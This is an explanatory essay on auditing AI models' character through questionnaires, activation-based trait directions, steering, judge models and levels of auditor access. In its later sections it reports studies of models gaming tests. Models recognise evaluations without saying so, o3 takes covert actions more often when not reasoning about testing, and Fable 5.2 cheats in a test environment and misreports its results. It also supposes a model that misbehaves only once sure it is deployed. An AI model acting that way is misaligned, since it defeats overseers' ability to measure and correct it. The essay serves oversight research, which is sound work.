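# Who can audit an AI model's character from its internal activations

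## What does an internal readout of character need that a questionnaire does not?

The character of an AI language model is the set of stable dispositions it shows across conversations, such as how honest and warm it is and how readily it flatters. Developers deliberately shape these dispositions in the later stages of training, and users rely on them. Researchers and auditors have two broad ways of checking a model's character. They can question the model and score its written answers, as a psychologist scores a personality inventory, or they can record the numbers it computes internally while it answers and calculate a trait score from those. Anyone with an account can question a commercial model, but recording the internal numbers of a closed model requires access that only the developer has or can grant.

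The gap in access determines who can check a developer's account of its own model, but it is easy to overstate. An auditor does not need to take a copy of the model to get an internal score, and some ways of scoring a questionnaire already need a little more than text.

### Weights, activations and the public interface

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. This computation runs through a stack of layers. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer uses the list to compute changes that it adds to those numbers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The list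 is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers speak of "activation space" and of directions in it. Activations differ for every text and disappear when the computation ends unless someone saves them.

Weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer does to the list. After training, they stay the same whatever a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and record or alter any activation. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell use of the model through an application programming interface (API), a documented format in which a customer's program sends text and gets text back.

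The documentation for these interfaces shows what an outsider can see. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its API call, a caller sends text, images or files and receives text. The caller can also request extras from a fixed list, which includes the log probability of each output token (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token) and the model's reasoning in encrypted form, but not activations. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's format call Claude models. This layer returns less. It silently ignores most unsupported fields, including requests for log probabilities, so a program that asks for them receives only the text, with no error message.

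### Giving and scoring a questionnaire

A questionnaire can be run through such an interface. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain inventory of 300 short statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5. It measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers sent each statement in a new chat so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, which took 300 short calls per model. They used a system message, the standing instruction that precedes the user's text, to tell the model to act as a respondent and output exactly one of the valid answers. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token every time. Ten of the models were closed, so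 the researchers queried them through the developers' own APIs and used a pattern-matching script to extract the answers from the replies.

Scoring takes slightly more thought than adding up the answers, because a respondent can lean towards one end of the scale whatever the statement is about. Inventories therefore mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things", for neuroticism), with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool"). Meyer and colleagues model an answer *x* as

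x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, *θ* is the trait and *b* is the lean. The average forward answer *F* then estimates θ + b, and the average reverse answer *R* estimates 2m − θ + b. Half the difference isolates the trait and half the sum isolates the lean:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items of a five-point scale has a trait score of 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, a little above the midpoint, and a lean of (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A scorer who used only the forward items would have reported 4.2. The correction matters because Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between their models to the lean, against 9–16% among people. But an auditor can make it from the written answers alone, without access to the model's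 internals.

Some questionnaire scoring uses information from slightly inside the model: the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from a short biographical sketch, an instruction, the item and the allowed responses. They then compared the log probabilities of the possible continuations, such as "1" and "5", and counted the highest-ranked option as the answer. They repeated each test across 1,250 combinations of sketch and wording, which gave them a spread of scores for one model rather than a single number. A peer-reviewed version was later published as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

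An outsider could attempt something similar through OpenAI's interface, provided all the response options appear among the alternatives it returns, but not through Anthropic's compatibility layer. Meyer and colleagues faced the same limit. They ran only the basic procedure on the ten closed models in their sample. On the 46 open-weight models, they also tested whether their results held when they used token probabilities instead of written answers, and when they changed the option order and context.

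### Extracting a trait direction

An internal readout relies on the observation that a model's activations tend to shift in a consistent direction when the model shows a trait. An auditor who can find that direction can score a new reply by how far its activations lie along it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe a full procedure for finding the direction in a model's activations that separates its default persona, the helpful AI assistant, from the other characters it can play. They worked with three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion weights. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts to bring out each one. They also prepared 240 questions whose answers should vary with the speaker's character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They asked every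 question under each system prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 per model. For the default persona, they asked the same questions under four neutral system prompts, such as an instruction to respond as itself, and once with no system prompt, which produced another 1,200 replies per model.

A model prompted to play a ghost may decline, or answer as an AI with a few ghostly touches. The researchers therefore used a second model, gpt-4.1-mini, to judge whether each reply played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. They discarded the replies that did not play the role, and kept a role only if at least one of the other two categories had ten or more replies. Without this filter, the average for "ghost" would include many ordinary assistant replies, which would obscure the contrast between the two.

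The steps up to here use only text. The researchers then recorded the residual stream for the surviving replies, usually at the middle layer. They averaged it over all the tokens in each reply and over all the replies for a role, keeping fully played and partly played replies separate. Each average is a list of numbers called a role vector, so a role such as robot could have two. They computed the axis by subtracting the mean of the vectors for fully played roles from the mean activation of the default Assistant.

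Lu and colleagues cross-checked the axis using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The leading direction among the role vectors ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other. Its cosine similarity with the axis exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Lu and colleagues still recommend the simple subtraction to anyone repeating the work on a new model, because the leading component there is not guaranteed to be the Assistant direction.

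The same method works for traits in the everyday sense. Lu and colleagues repeated it with 240 traits in place of the roles and compared the resulting vectors with the axis. The vectors for "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, while those for "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other.

Later work has kept the core of the method and varied the details. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast from 40 neutral prompts that could plausibly be addressed to either an assistant or a persona such as Poppy, a talking dog. Its axis points the opposite way, from the Assistant towards the personas, so a high score means the model is less like the Assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses five roles from the far end of the published Assistant Axis as its negative pole, and its direction has a cosine similarity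 of 0.831 to the original. That is close agreement, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. But the directions are still about 34 degrees apart, so two auditors who made these two sets of choices would not report the same scores. A readout therefore needs to be published with its prompts, filter and layer, just as a questionnaire score needs to be published with its items.

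### Projecting a reply onto the direction

Write μ₊ for the mean activation with the trait and μ₋ for the mean without it. The trait direction is the difference between them, divided by its own length so that it has length 1:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The score of a new reply with mean activation *h* is its projection onto that direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

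score = h · v

Suppose a model had three activations instead of the thousands a real one has. The mean is (3, 1, 2) with the trait and (1, 1, 0.5) without it. The difference is (2, 0, 1.5), and its length is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, so the unit direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A new reply with activations (2, 5, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

The new reply's projection of 2.2 can't be interpreted on its own because projections have no natural unit, but the two reference means provide a scale. The "without" mean projects to 1.1 and the "with" mean to 3.6, so the new reply lies (2.2 − 1.1)/(3.6 − 1.1) = 44% of the way from the "without" mean to the "with" mean.

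The middle entry of the new reply, 5, is far from anything in either mean, but it doesn't affect the score because the direction has a zero there. This makes projection useful, because most of what is in a model's activations relates to the subject and wording of the text. When Lu and colleagues examined 18,777 assistant replies to prompts from a public chat dataset, the components of their persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. They think the remainder probably reflects content and syntax. Projection discards it, provided that content and syntax didn't differ systematically between the two sets of replies used to compute the direction. If the "warm" replies were all about family and the "cold" ones all about tax, the direction would partly measure subject matter. The main protection against this is to ask the same questions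 in both conditions, as Lu and colleagues did.

A projection scores a single reply, but character is supposed to be a property of the model, so an auditor needs to score replies from many conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and projected the replies turn by turn. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next reply. An auditor who scored only coding sessions would miss this movement and judge the model too favorably.

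A model's position on a single axis, such as the Assistant Axis, also does not settle whether it will behave badly. The further a reply lay from the Assistant end, the more harmful the next answer tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon prompt led to harmful answers more often than the angel prompt. This suggests that an audit of honesty or flattery should use a direction extracted for that specific trait and treat the Assistant Axis as a general warning sign at most.

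### Checking that the direction does something

A direction can track a trait without having any influence on it. For example, warm replies may also tend to be longer, and the direction may have picked up length. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and checking how the text changes. In the three-number example, adding two units of the direction to (2, 5, 1) gives (3.6, 5, 2.2), which projects to 4.2, beyond the average for replies that show the trait. If the direction influences the model's behaviour, the text should now show more of the trait.

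Lu and colleagues ran this check by steering models both away from the Assistant and towards it. They picked 50 roles that the models normally adopt while still presenting themselves as AI, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen 3 32B in the debugger role gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The researchers also tested steering towards the Assistant on 1,100 prompts designed to extract harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. The unsteered models complied between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, and steering cut the rate significantly.

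They also tried a gentler intervention, which they call activation capping. It leaves a reply alone unless its projection falls below a floor *τ*, and then tops it up to the floor:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The toy reply's score of 2.2 is 1.4 below the floor of 3.6, so the formula adds 1.4 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) and moves the reply to (3.12, 5, 1.84). Capping across eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. This is about as good as evidence about the direction could be, because a correction along a single line, made only when a reply fell below the floor, changed behaviour in the expected way and had little other effect. Language models judged that behaviour, though one of them agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a 200-reply sample.

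### The least access each step needs

An internal readout and a questionnaire both involve writing prompts, collecting replies and filtering them with a judge model. An outsider can do all of this through an ordinary API. The readout differs from the questionnaire in three places.

To derive a direction, the auditor needs activation readings on prompts the auditor chooses, including the system prompt. The readings can be very coarse because the method subtracts one average from another. An auditor could tell the developer which replies passed the filter and receive two averaged lists of activations, one for each condition. The calculation doesn't require token-by-token records from every layer, although an auditor would probably want several layers to choose a good one.

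An internal readout also needs examples of the model showing the trait. To find the direction for cruelty in a model's activations, someone has to get the model to be cruel a few hundred times, and a model with strong safety training may refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of a model with minimal safety mitigations among the things companies can offer auditors, so that refusals don't distort tests of capability. Such a version would help here too, but it is a slightly different model, so an auditor would have to confirm that a direction found in it still works in the model on sale.

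An auditor can score a model using a direction borrowed from the developer instead of deriving one. But a borrowed direction reflects the choices of whoever derived it, and it may fit poorly under other conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares persona vectors derived in different languages with the English one. The average cosine similarity is 0.918 for high-resource languages, which have plentiful training text, and 0.713 for low-resource ones. An auditor studying a model's character in a low-resource language therefore has reason to derive a new direction in that language.

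To score the model, the auditor needs only one number for each reply in the test conversations. Projection is linear, so the average of the projections of all the tokens equals the projection of their average. A developer that holds the direction can compute this number on its own servers and send the auditor only the result, such as 2.2. The auditor can then calculate the score, but cannot try a second direction on the same replies or notice anything else odd in the activations.

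Checking causation requires changing the activations while the model runs, which takes a separate permission from reading them. The auditor could give the developer a direction and a strength, have the developer add the direction to the activations at that strength, and receive only the model's text output. An audit that skips this step can still report a score, but it has weaker grounds for saying what the score measures.

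An auditor can perform all of these operations without holding the weights, because the developer can run the model and return activations, averages or scores. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an API can give evaluators this kind of deep access while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues likewise list model internals and model weights as separate items that a company can grant. An auditor who does have the weights, and the hardware to run the model, can read and write whatever they like. Lu and colleagues took this route, and say they chose open-weight models because they needed access to model internals. But since a readout doesn't require the auditor to hold the weights, a developer's refusal to release them does not by itself justify refusing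 a readout.

### Names for levels of access

Auditors describe their level of access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in any internal number would change the output), and lets them fine-tune the model (train it further).

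Casper and colleagues add a category called de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. This access suits the internal readout particularly well because an auditor could carry out the whole Assistant Axis procedure, including steering and capping.

In these terms, a questionnaire requires black-box access if it is scored from written answers and grey-box access if it is scored from token probabilities. Deriving a direction and scoring replies with it requires grey-box access that includes activations. Steering requires white-box access or de facto white-box access.

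Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box, which matches the split between scoring and steering. They also class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box. Charnock and colleagues class access to a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", as black-box, but the glossary of Brundage and colleagues lists it under grey-box. So when an audit report mentions grey-box access, the auditor may have had activations from every layer or only the log probabilities that OpenAI offers any customer. Only the activations would have allowed an internal readout. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. For a character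 audit, a useful disclosure would state which internal quantities the auditor could read, on whose prompts, and whether the auditor could change them.

Auditors can also be given access to documents and data, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. It covers training data, source code, methodology, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. Neither a questionnaire nor a readout requires any of this, but both are hard to interpret without some of it. An auditor needs to know the system prompt the product runs under, since a different prompt can bring out a different character. The auditor can also compare a score against the model specification, a document describing how the developer intends the model to behave. Charnock and colleagues place the system prompt and the specification in the lowest tier of disclosure, which even a company that prioritizes secrecy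 might offer.

Published questionnaires are all over the internet, so a model may have learned how people usually answer them. Meyer and colleagues found that answers to personality items were more consistent than answers to items about risk-taking, and suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests. An auditor who could search the training data could check whether it contains a given questionnaire and typical answers to it. A readout is less exposed to this problem because its score comes from how the model processes ordinary conversations, which need not contain any test items.

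The table shows who can take each measurement on each kind of model. "Developer" includes anyone the developer has given the weights to.

| Kind of model | Questionnaire, from written answers | Questionnaire, from token probabilities | Internal readout | Steering check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Anyone who can run the model or reach a hosted copy | Anyone who can run the model | Anyone who can run the model | Anyone who can run the model |
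| Closed, with a public API | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account if the API returns log probabilities; otherwise the developer and outsiders it supplies with them | The developer, and outsiders to whom it returns activations or scores | The developer, and outsiders whose directions it agrees to add |
| Closed and unreleased | The developer, and outsiders with early access to query the model | The developer, and outsiders whose early access includes log probabilities | The developer, and outsiders to whom it returns activations or scores | The developer, and outsiders whose directions it agrees to add |

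## What can an auditor learn about a model's character through a public interface?

An auditor can use a closed model's public interface to learn how the model describes itself, roughly how often it misbehaves in ordinary chat, and whether either has changed since the last test. The main weakness of such tests is that many recent models can distinguish them from ordinary use, and an outsider usually can't see when they do.

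### Rewording and reordering an inventory

An auditor can check for memorized answers by rewording the inventory. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased every item in an 18-item inventory, keeping its meaning and scoring direction, and gave the new version to eight models ten times each. The resulting 32 scale means correlated at 0.99 with the originals and differed from them by 0.15 scale points on average. The models' answers were therefore not just memorized responses to the published sentences.

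*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and morality. Most models answered alternative forms of the items about as consistently as people do, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to the racism scale stayed consistent, and only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to the sexism scale did. Both are small models from 2024.

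A score can survive rewording and still reveal little about the trait. A model that leans towards high numbers will pick them for the paraphrased item too. Meyer and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's average answer on forward-keyed items with its average on reverse-keyed ones. If models differ mainly in the trait, those that score high on one set should score low on the other, and the correlation *ρ* across models is negative. If they differ mainly in their lean, it is positive. Leaving item noise aside, the share of variation due to the lean is

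share = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, *ρ* was −0.82 among 20,993 people (a share of 9%) and +0.68 among the 56 models (84%). The other four traits showed the same reversal, and it persisted when the researchers dropped five models that had given every item the same number.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire's reliability, does not detect this problem. It measures how closely the answers to different items move together, and a lean toward one end of the scale moves them together just as a trait would. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on those with almost no reverse-keyed items, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, where about half the items are reverse-keyed, the answers hardly correlated and alpha fell as low as −0.52. An auditor or developer could therefore change a model's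 measured profile by choosing which items to include.

The ten closed models did better than the open-weight ones, averaging 0.23 on the study's index of lean, compared with 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. Since most of the sample was open-weight, the overall figures may overstate the problem for the commercial models most people use. But the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also shifted substantially between forward and reverse items.

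Balanced items correct for a model's tendency to agree, but not for its tendency to choose answers that look good. A model that always gives the approved answer will endorse "kind" items and reject "unkind" ones, just as a kind model would. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried to address this by asking models to choose between statements instead of rating them. Each of their 30 pairs combines statements about two different traits that sound equally desirable, so neither is obviously the better answer. They report a trade-off, which varies by model, between suppressing desirable answers and recovering the intended personality profile.

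### Scoring behaviour with a judge model

An auditor can also score what the model does instead of how it describes itself. Meyer and colleagues found that models also favour a label or position in psychologists' behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lottery A and lottery B. Free-text replies avoid this bias because there are no options to choose from, but someone has to judge them, and for thousands of replies the judge is usually another model.

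In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well public chats predict models' bad behaviour in private ChatGPT traffic, which they could access because they work at OpenAI. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of one million that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and asked GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. Some of these are close to character traits, such as concealing uncertainty, encouraging emotional reliance and claiming real-world experiences.

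On average, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 3.6, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. An auditor who estimates a rate of 0.1% should therefore allow for a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1%. Because the behaviours' rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, estimates this imprecise still separated common failures from rare ones. They also partly preserved the ranking of models within each category, with an average correlation of 0.57 between the predicted and true rankings.

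An auditor needs many replies to detect rare behaviour. If a behaviour's true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100,000 replies, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour whose true rate is 0.003%. With 10,000 replies, the behaviour has to be ten times as common for the auditor to have the same chance.

The estimates were least accurate for honesty. Six of the categories relate mainly to agentic work, in which the model uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks, and their errors were about 37 times as large as those of the other categories. These six include misrepresenting completed work, lying about tools, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. WildChat consists mostly of short chats with older models, so it has few conversations in which a model could misrepresent completed work or lie about tools.

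Short chats also miss changes in character over a long conversation, such as the drift away from the Assistant that Lu and colleagues observed in therapy-like exchanges. An auditor needs long interviews to detect these changes. In such interviews, a person or another model questions the target over many turns, and a judge scores the whole transcript. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, automates this with invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll compared the two approaches by putting 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973.

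Such close agreement is surprising, because Petri targets serious failures such as deception and resisting oversight, which WildChat rarely provokes. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, including ordinary faults such as hallucination. If so, an auditor can learn little about any particular trait from a single alignment ranking. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Switching judges barely changed the order, but the second judge, o3, was also an OpenAI model.

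### Follow-up questions

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) use a model's answers about itself as data without assuming they are true. After the model answers a question, they ask it roughly 50 yes/no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?", and record the probability that it answers "yes" to each one. A simple linear classifier then learns which weighted combination of these probabilities best predicts whether the original answer was right.

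The method can work even if the model is wrong about itself on every question, as long as its probabilities differ between good and bad answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, where AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). The models' stated confidence after answering, used alone, reached 0.45 and 0.55. On open-ended factual questions, the method often beat a classifier trained on the model's activations, though that classifier used only the activations at the last token of the text.

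A second experiment is closer to an audit of character. Sam and colleagues gave some copies of a model a system prompt telling it to answer wrongly or to slip bugs into code, and gave other copies a helpful prompt. A classifier then told the two groups apart using only the follow-up answers. Its accuracy on factual questions was 87% for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini, and on code it was 99% and 100%. The experiment did not test personality traits, and both models are now old. An auditor could try the same approach on flattery, but would first need people or a judge model to label a few hundred replies as flattering or not.

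If an API doesn't return probabilities, the auditor can ask each question *k* times and count the yeses. The estimate's error is about √(p(1 − p)/k), where *p* is the true probability of a yes, so 100 repeats give an error of 0.05 when *p* is 0.5. Fifty questions would then take 5,000 short calls for every reply. Sam and colleagues show that the classifier's error shrinks at the rate 1/√n + √n/k, where *n* is the number of labelled replies, so *k* has to grow faster than √n for the error to approach zero. In their tests, a limited number of samples worked about as well as the true probabilities.

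### Advantages and practical limits

Outside tests are easy to repeat and to extend to new models. Meyer and colleagues could compare five companies' closed models with dozens of open ones because they needed nobody's cooperation. Sheahan and Carroll could test their employer's competitors, which they couldn't have done using private user conversations because developers can't share those with one another. Readers also have less reason to suspect that someone left out an awkward result, because the developer doesn't choose the tester or review the findings.

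But an outsider often can't be sure what they are testing. An auditor who calls an API writes the system prompt, while a consumer app adds the developer's own, which may be secret. A score from the API therefore applies to the model under the auditor's prompt, not to the product most people use. Sheahan and Carroll avoided this problem by running their models with the same safety systems as ChatGPT. An outsider could not fully reproduce that setup, so an outsider's errors would probably be larger.

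The developer can also replace the model behind a name without announcing it. Meyer and colleagues gave the closed models the personality inventory on 15 April 2026 and the risk tasks on 27 May. They recorded the dates, but the API replies don't prove that the same weights produced both sets of answers. Follow-up questions offer a partial check. Sam and colleagues used them to tell models of different sizes apart, which would help catch a provider that passes off a cheaper model as a better one. A small update to the same model would be harder to detect.

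Developers also withhold some useful text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI returns only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google shows the full reasoning in its web console, but its API returns only a signed code in its place. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, most categories were little affected, and the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the doubts a model leaves out of its answer may appear only in its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report whether third parties can see the raw reasoning, and notes that current disclosures about it rest largely on the developers' own tests.

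Rate limits, which cap how much an account can send per minute, slow down any method that needs hundreds of thousands of calls. Terms of use are a more awkward obstacle, because an auditor has to send prompts that look like misuse to find out whether a model can be cruel or deceptive. The auditor doesn't need permission to begin, but the developer can stop the work by suspending the account.

### Evaluation awareness

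Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, collects the main evidence that evaluation awareness weakens black-box testing. Apollo tests models for deception on behalf of their developers.

In an automated behavioural audit of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model, gives the full breakdown. The model showed awareness only in its text in 0.8% of turns, only in its activations in 6.5%, and in both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no awareness. The internal reading was incomplete too, since it detected awareness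 in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated it (0.3 of 1.1 percentage points).

Models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests and less likely to mention it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

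Anthropic's latest rates are higher, but they are shares of whole transcripts, so they can't be compared with the 6.5% of turns. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much the model's internal awareness of a test shaped its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

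An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions more often when it wasn't reasoning about being in a test. When the researchers edited such reasoning out, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

An outsider would have needed Mythos Preview's raw reasoning to count its stated cases. Finding the unstated cases and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 required reading the models' internals. The o3 experiment required rewriting a model's reasoning while it worked, which a standard API doesn't allow.

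Outsiders can still measure one effect of awareness by telling the model that it is being tested. Within days of Claude Fable 5.2's release, the independent tester peralice ran it in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. But the test needed only an ordinary account and one extra sentence, and it provides the kind of estimate that cheema found missing.

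### Are questionnaire scores worthless if the model can tell?

A model that can recognize a disguised test will also recognize a personality inventory, because ordinary users don't send 300 statements one at a time and ask for a rating from 1 to 5 on each. Whether the scores are still useful depends on how much recognizing the test changes the model's answers and on what the auditor wants the scores for.

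There is some evidence that awareness of being evaluated changes a model's answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier work in which several families of models moved towards the socially desirable end of the Big Five once they could infer that they were being evaluated. But awareness alone may not be the cause. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) told OpenAI's agents that they were in an evaluation and found no significant change in behaviour. Behaviour did change when the agents were told the evaluation's purpose, and a correct purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Questionnaires are probably more affected by this than most tests, because an item such as "I keep my cool" makes its purpose obvious.

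Testing can make a model behave better or worse, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. o3 and Fable 5.2 behaved better when they were thinking about being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite across six models, which did worse on safety evaluations than on comparable decisions in real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose.

A biased measurement can still be useful. When its reasoning was left unedited, o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time, so an auditor who never edited the reasoning would have underestimated the problem but still detected it. Similarly, if models tend to make themselves look good, a model that admits to flattering its users provides stronger evidence than one that denies it. A bias that shifted every model equally would also preserve their ranking, but nobody has shown that the shift is equal. Measurements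 can also be wrong for reasons other than test awareness. The lean that Meyer and colleagues found would probably remain even if no model could recognize a test, because it runs in both directions across models, which an effort to please would not produce.

*Deployment Awareness* raises a more serious objection, which is that a model with bad aims doesn't need to recognize tests. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real. A questionnaire could never catch such a model, because a questionnaire never looks like real use. Replaying real conversations is a better option, since *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that it produces rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in live traffic than traditional tests do. But a replayed chat may still lack the signs that would convince a careful model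 that its actions had consequences.

For a user, a stable self-description is a good guide to how the model will describe itself when asked, which is a real part of its character. A regulator can compare the self-description with the developer's published specification, and ask for an explanation if a model that should express uncertainty describes itself as always sure. Self-descriptions can also help detect changes to a model, because if its answers are nearly the same every time and then shift, someone has probably changed the weights or the prompt, whatever the answers meant.

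A model's self-reports are weak evidence about its conduct. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' self-reported traits correlated only weakly with their behaviour. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's accounts of its own work, they looked so honest that peralice suspected the grader had flagged cheating by mistake. But the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used.

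## How much better is an audit with access to the model's internals?

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't audit an AI system rigorously. They based this on existing research and did not compare audits with and without access to the model's internals. Other researchers have since made that comparison, with mixed results. Internal access helps most when the model's text doesn't settle the question and the auditor already knows what to look for. It helps much less when the auditor has to discover what is wrong with the model, and in some experiments it made the auditor worse.

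### The argument of 2024

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues reasoned that an auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs will cause trouble, and can show that a failure exists but not that none does. They listed several techniques that need more than queries:

- With gradients, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a bad answer, instead of searching by trial and error.
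- An auditor who can alter activations can attack the model from the inside, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with a prompt.
- Probes and other interpretability tools can indicate whether a model represents a particular concept, and which of its parts produce a behaviour.
- Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that safety training has only hidden.

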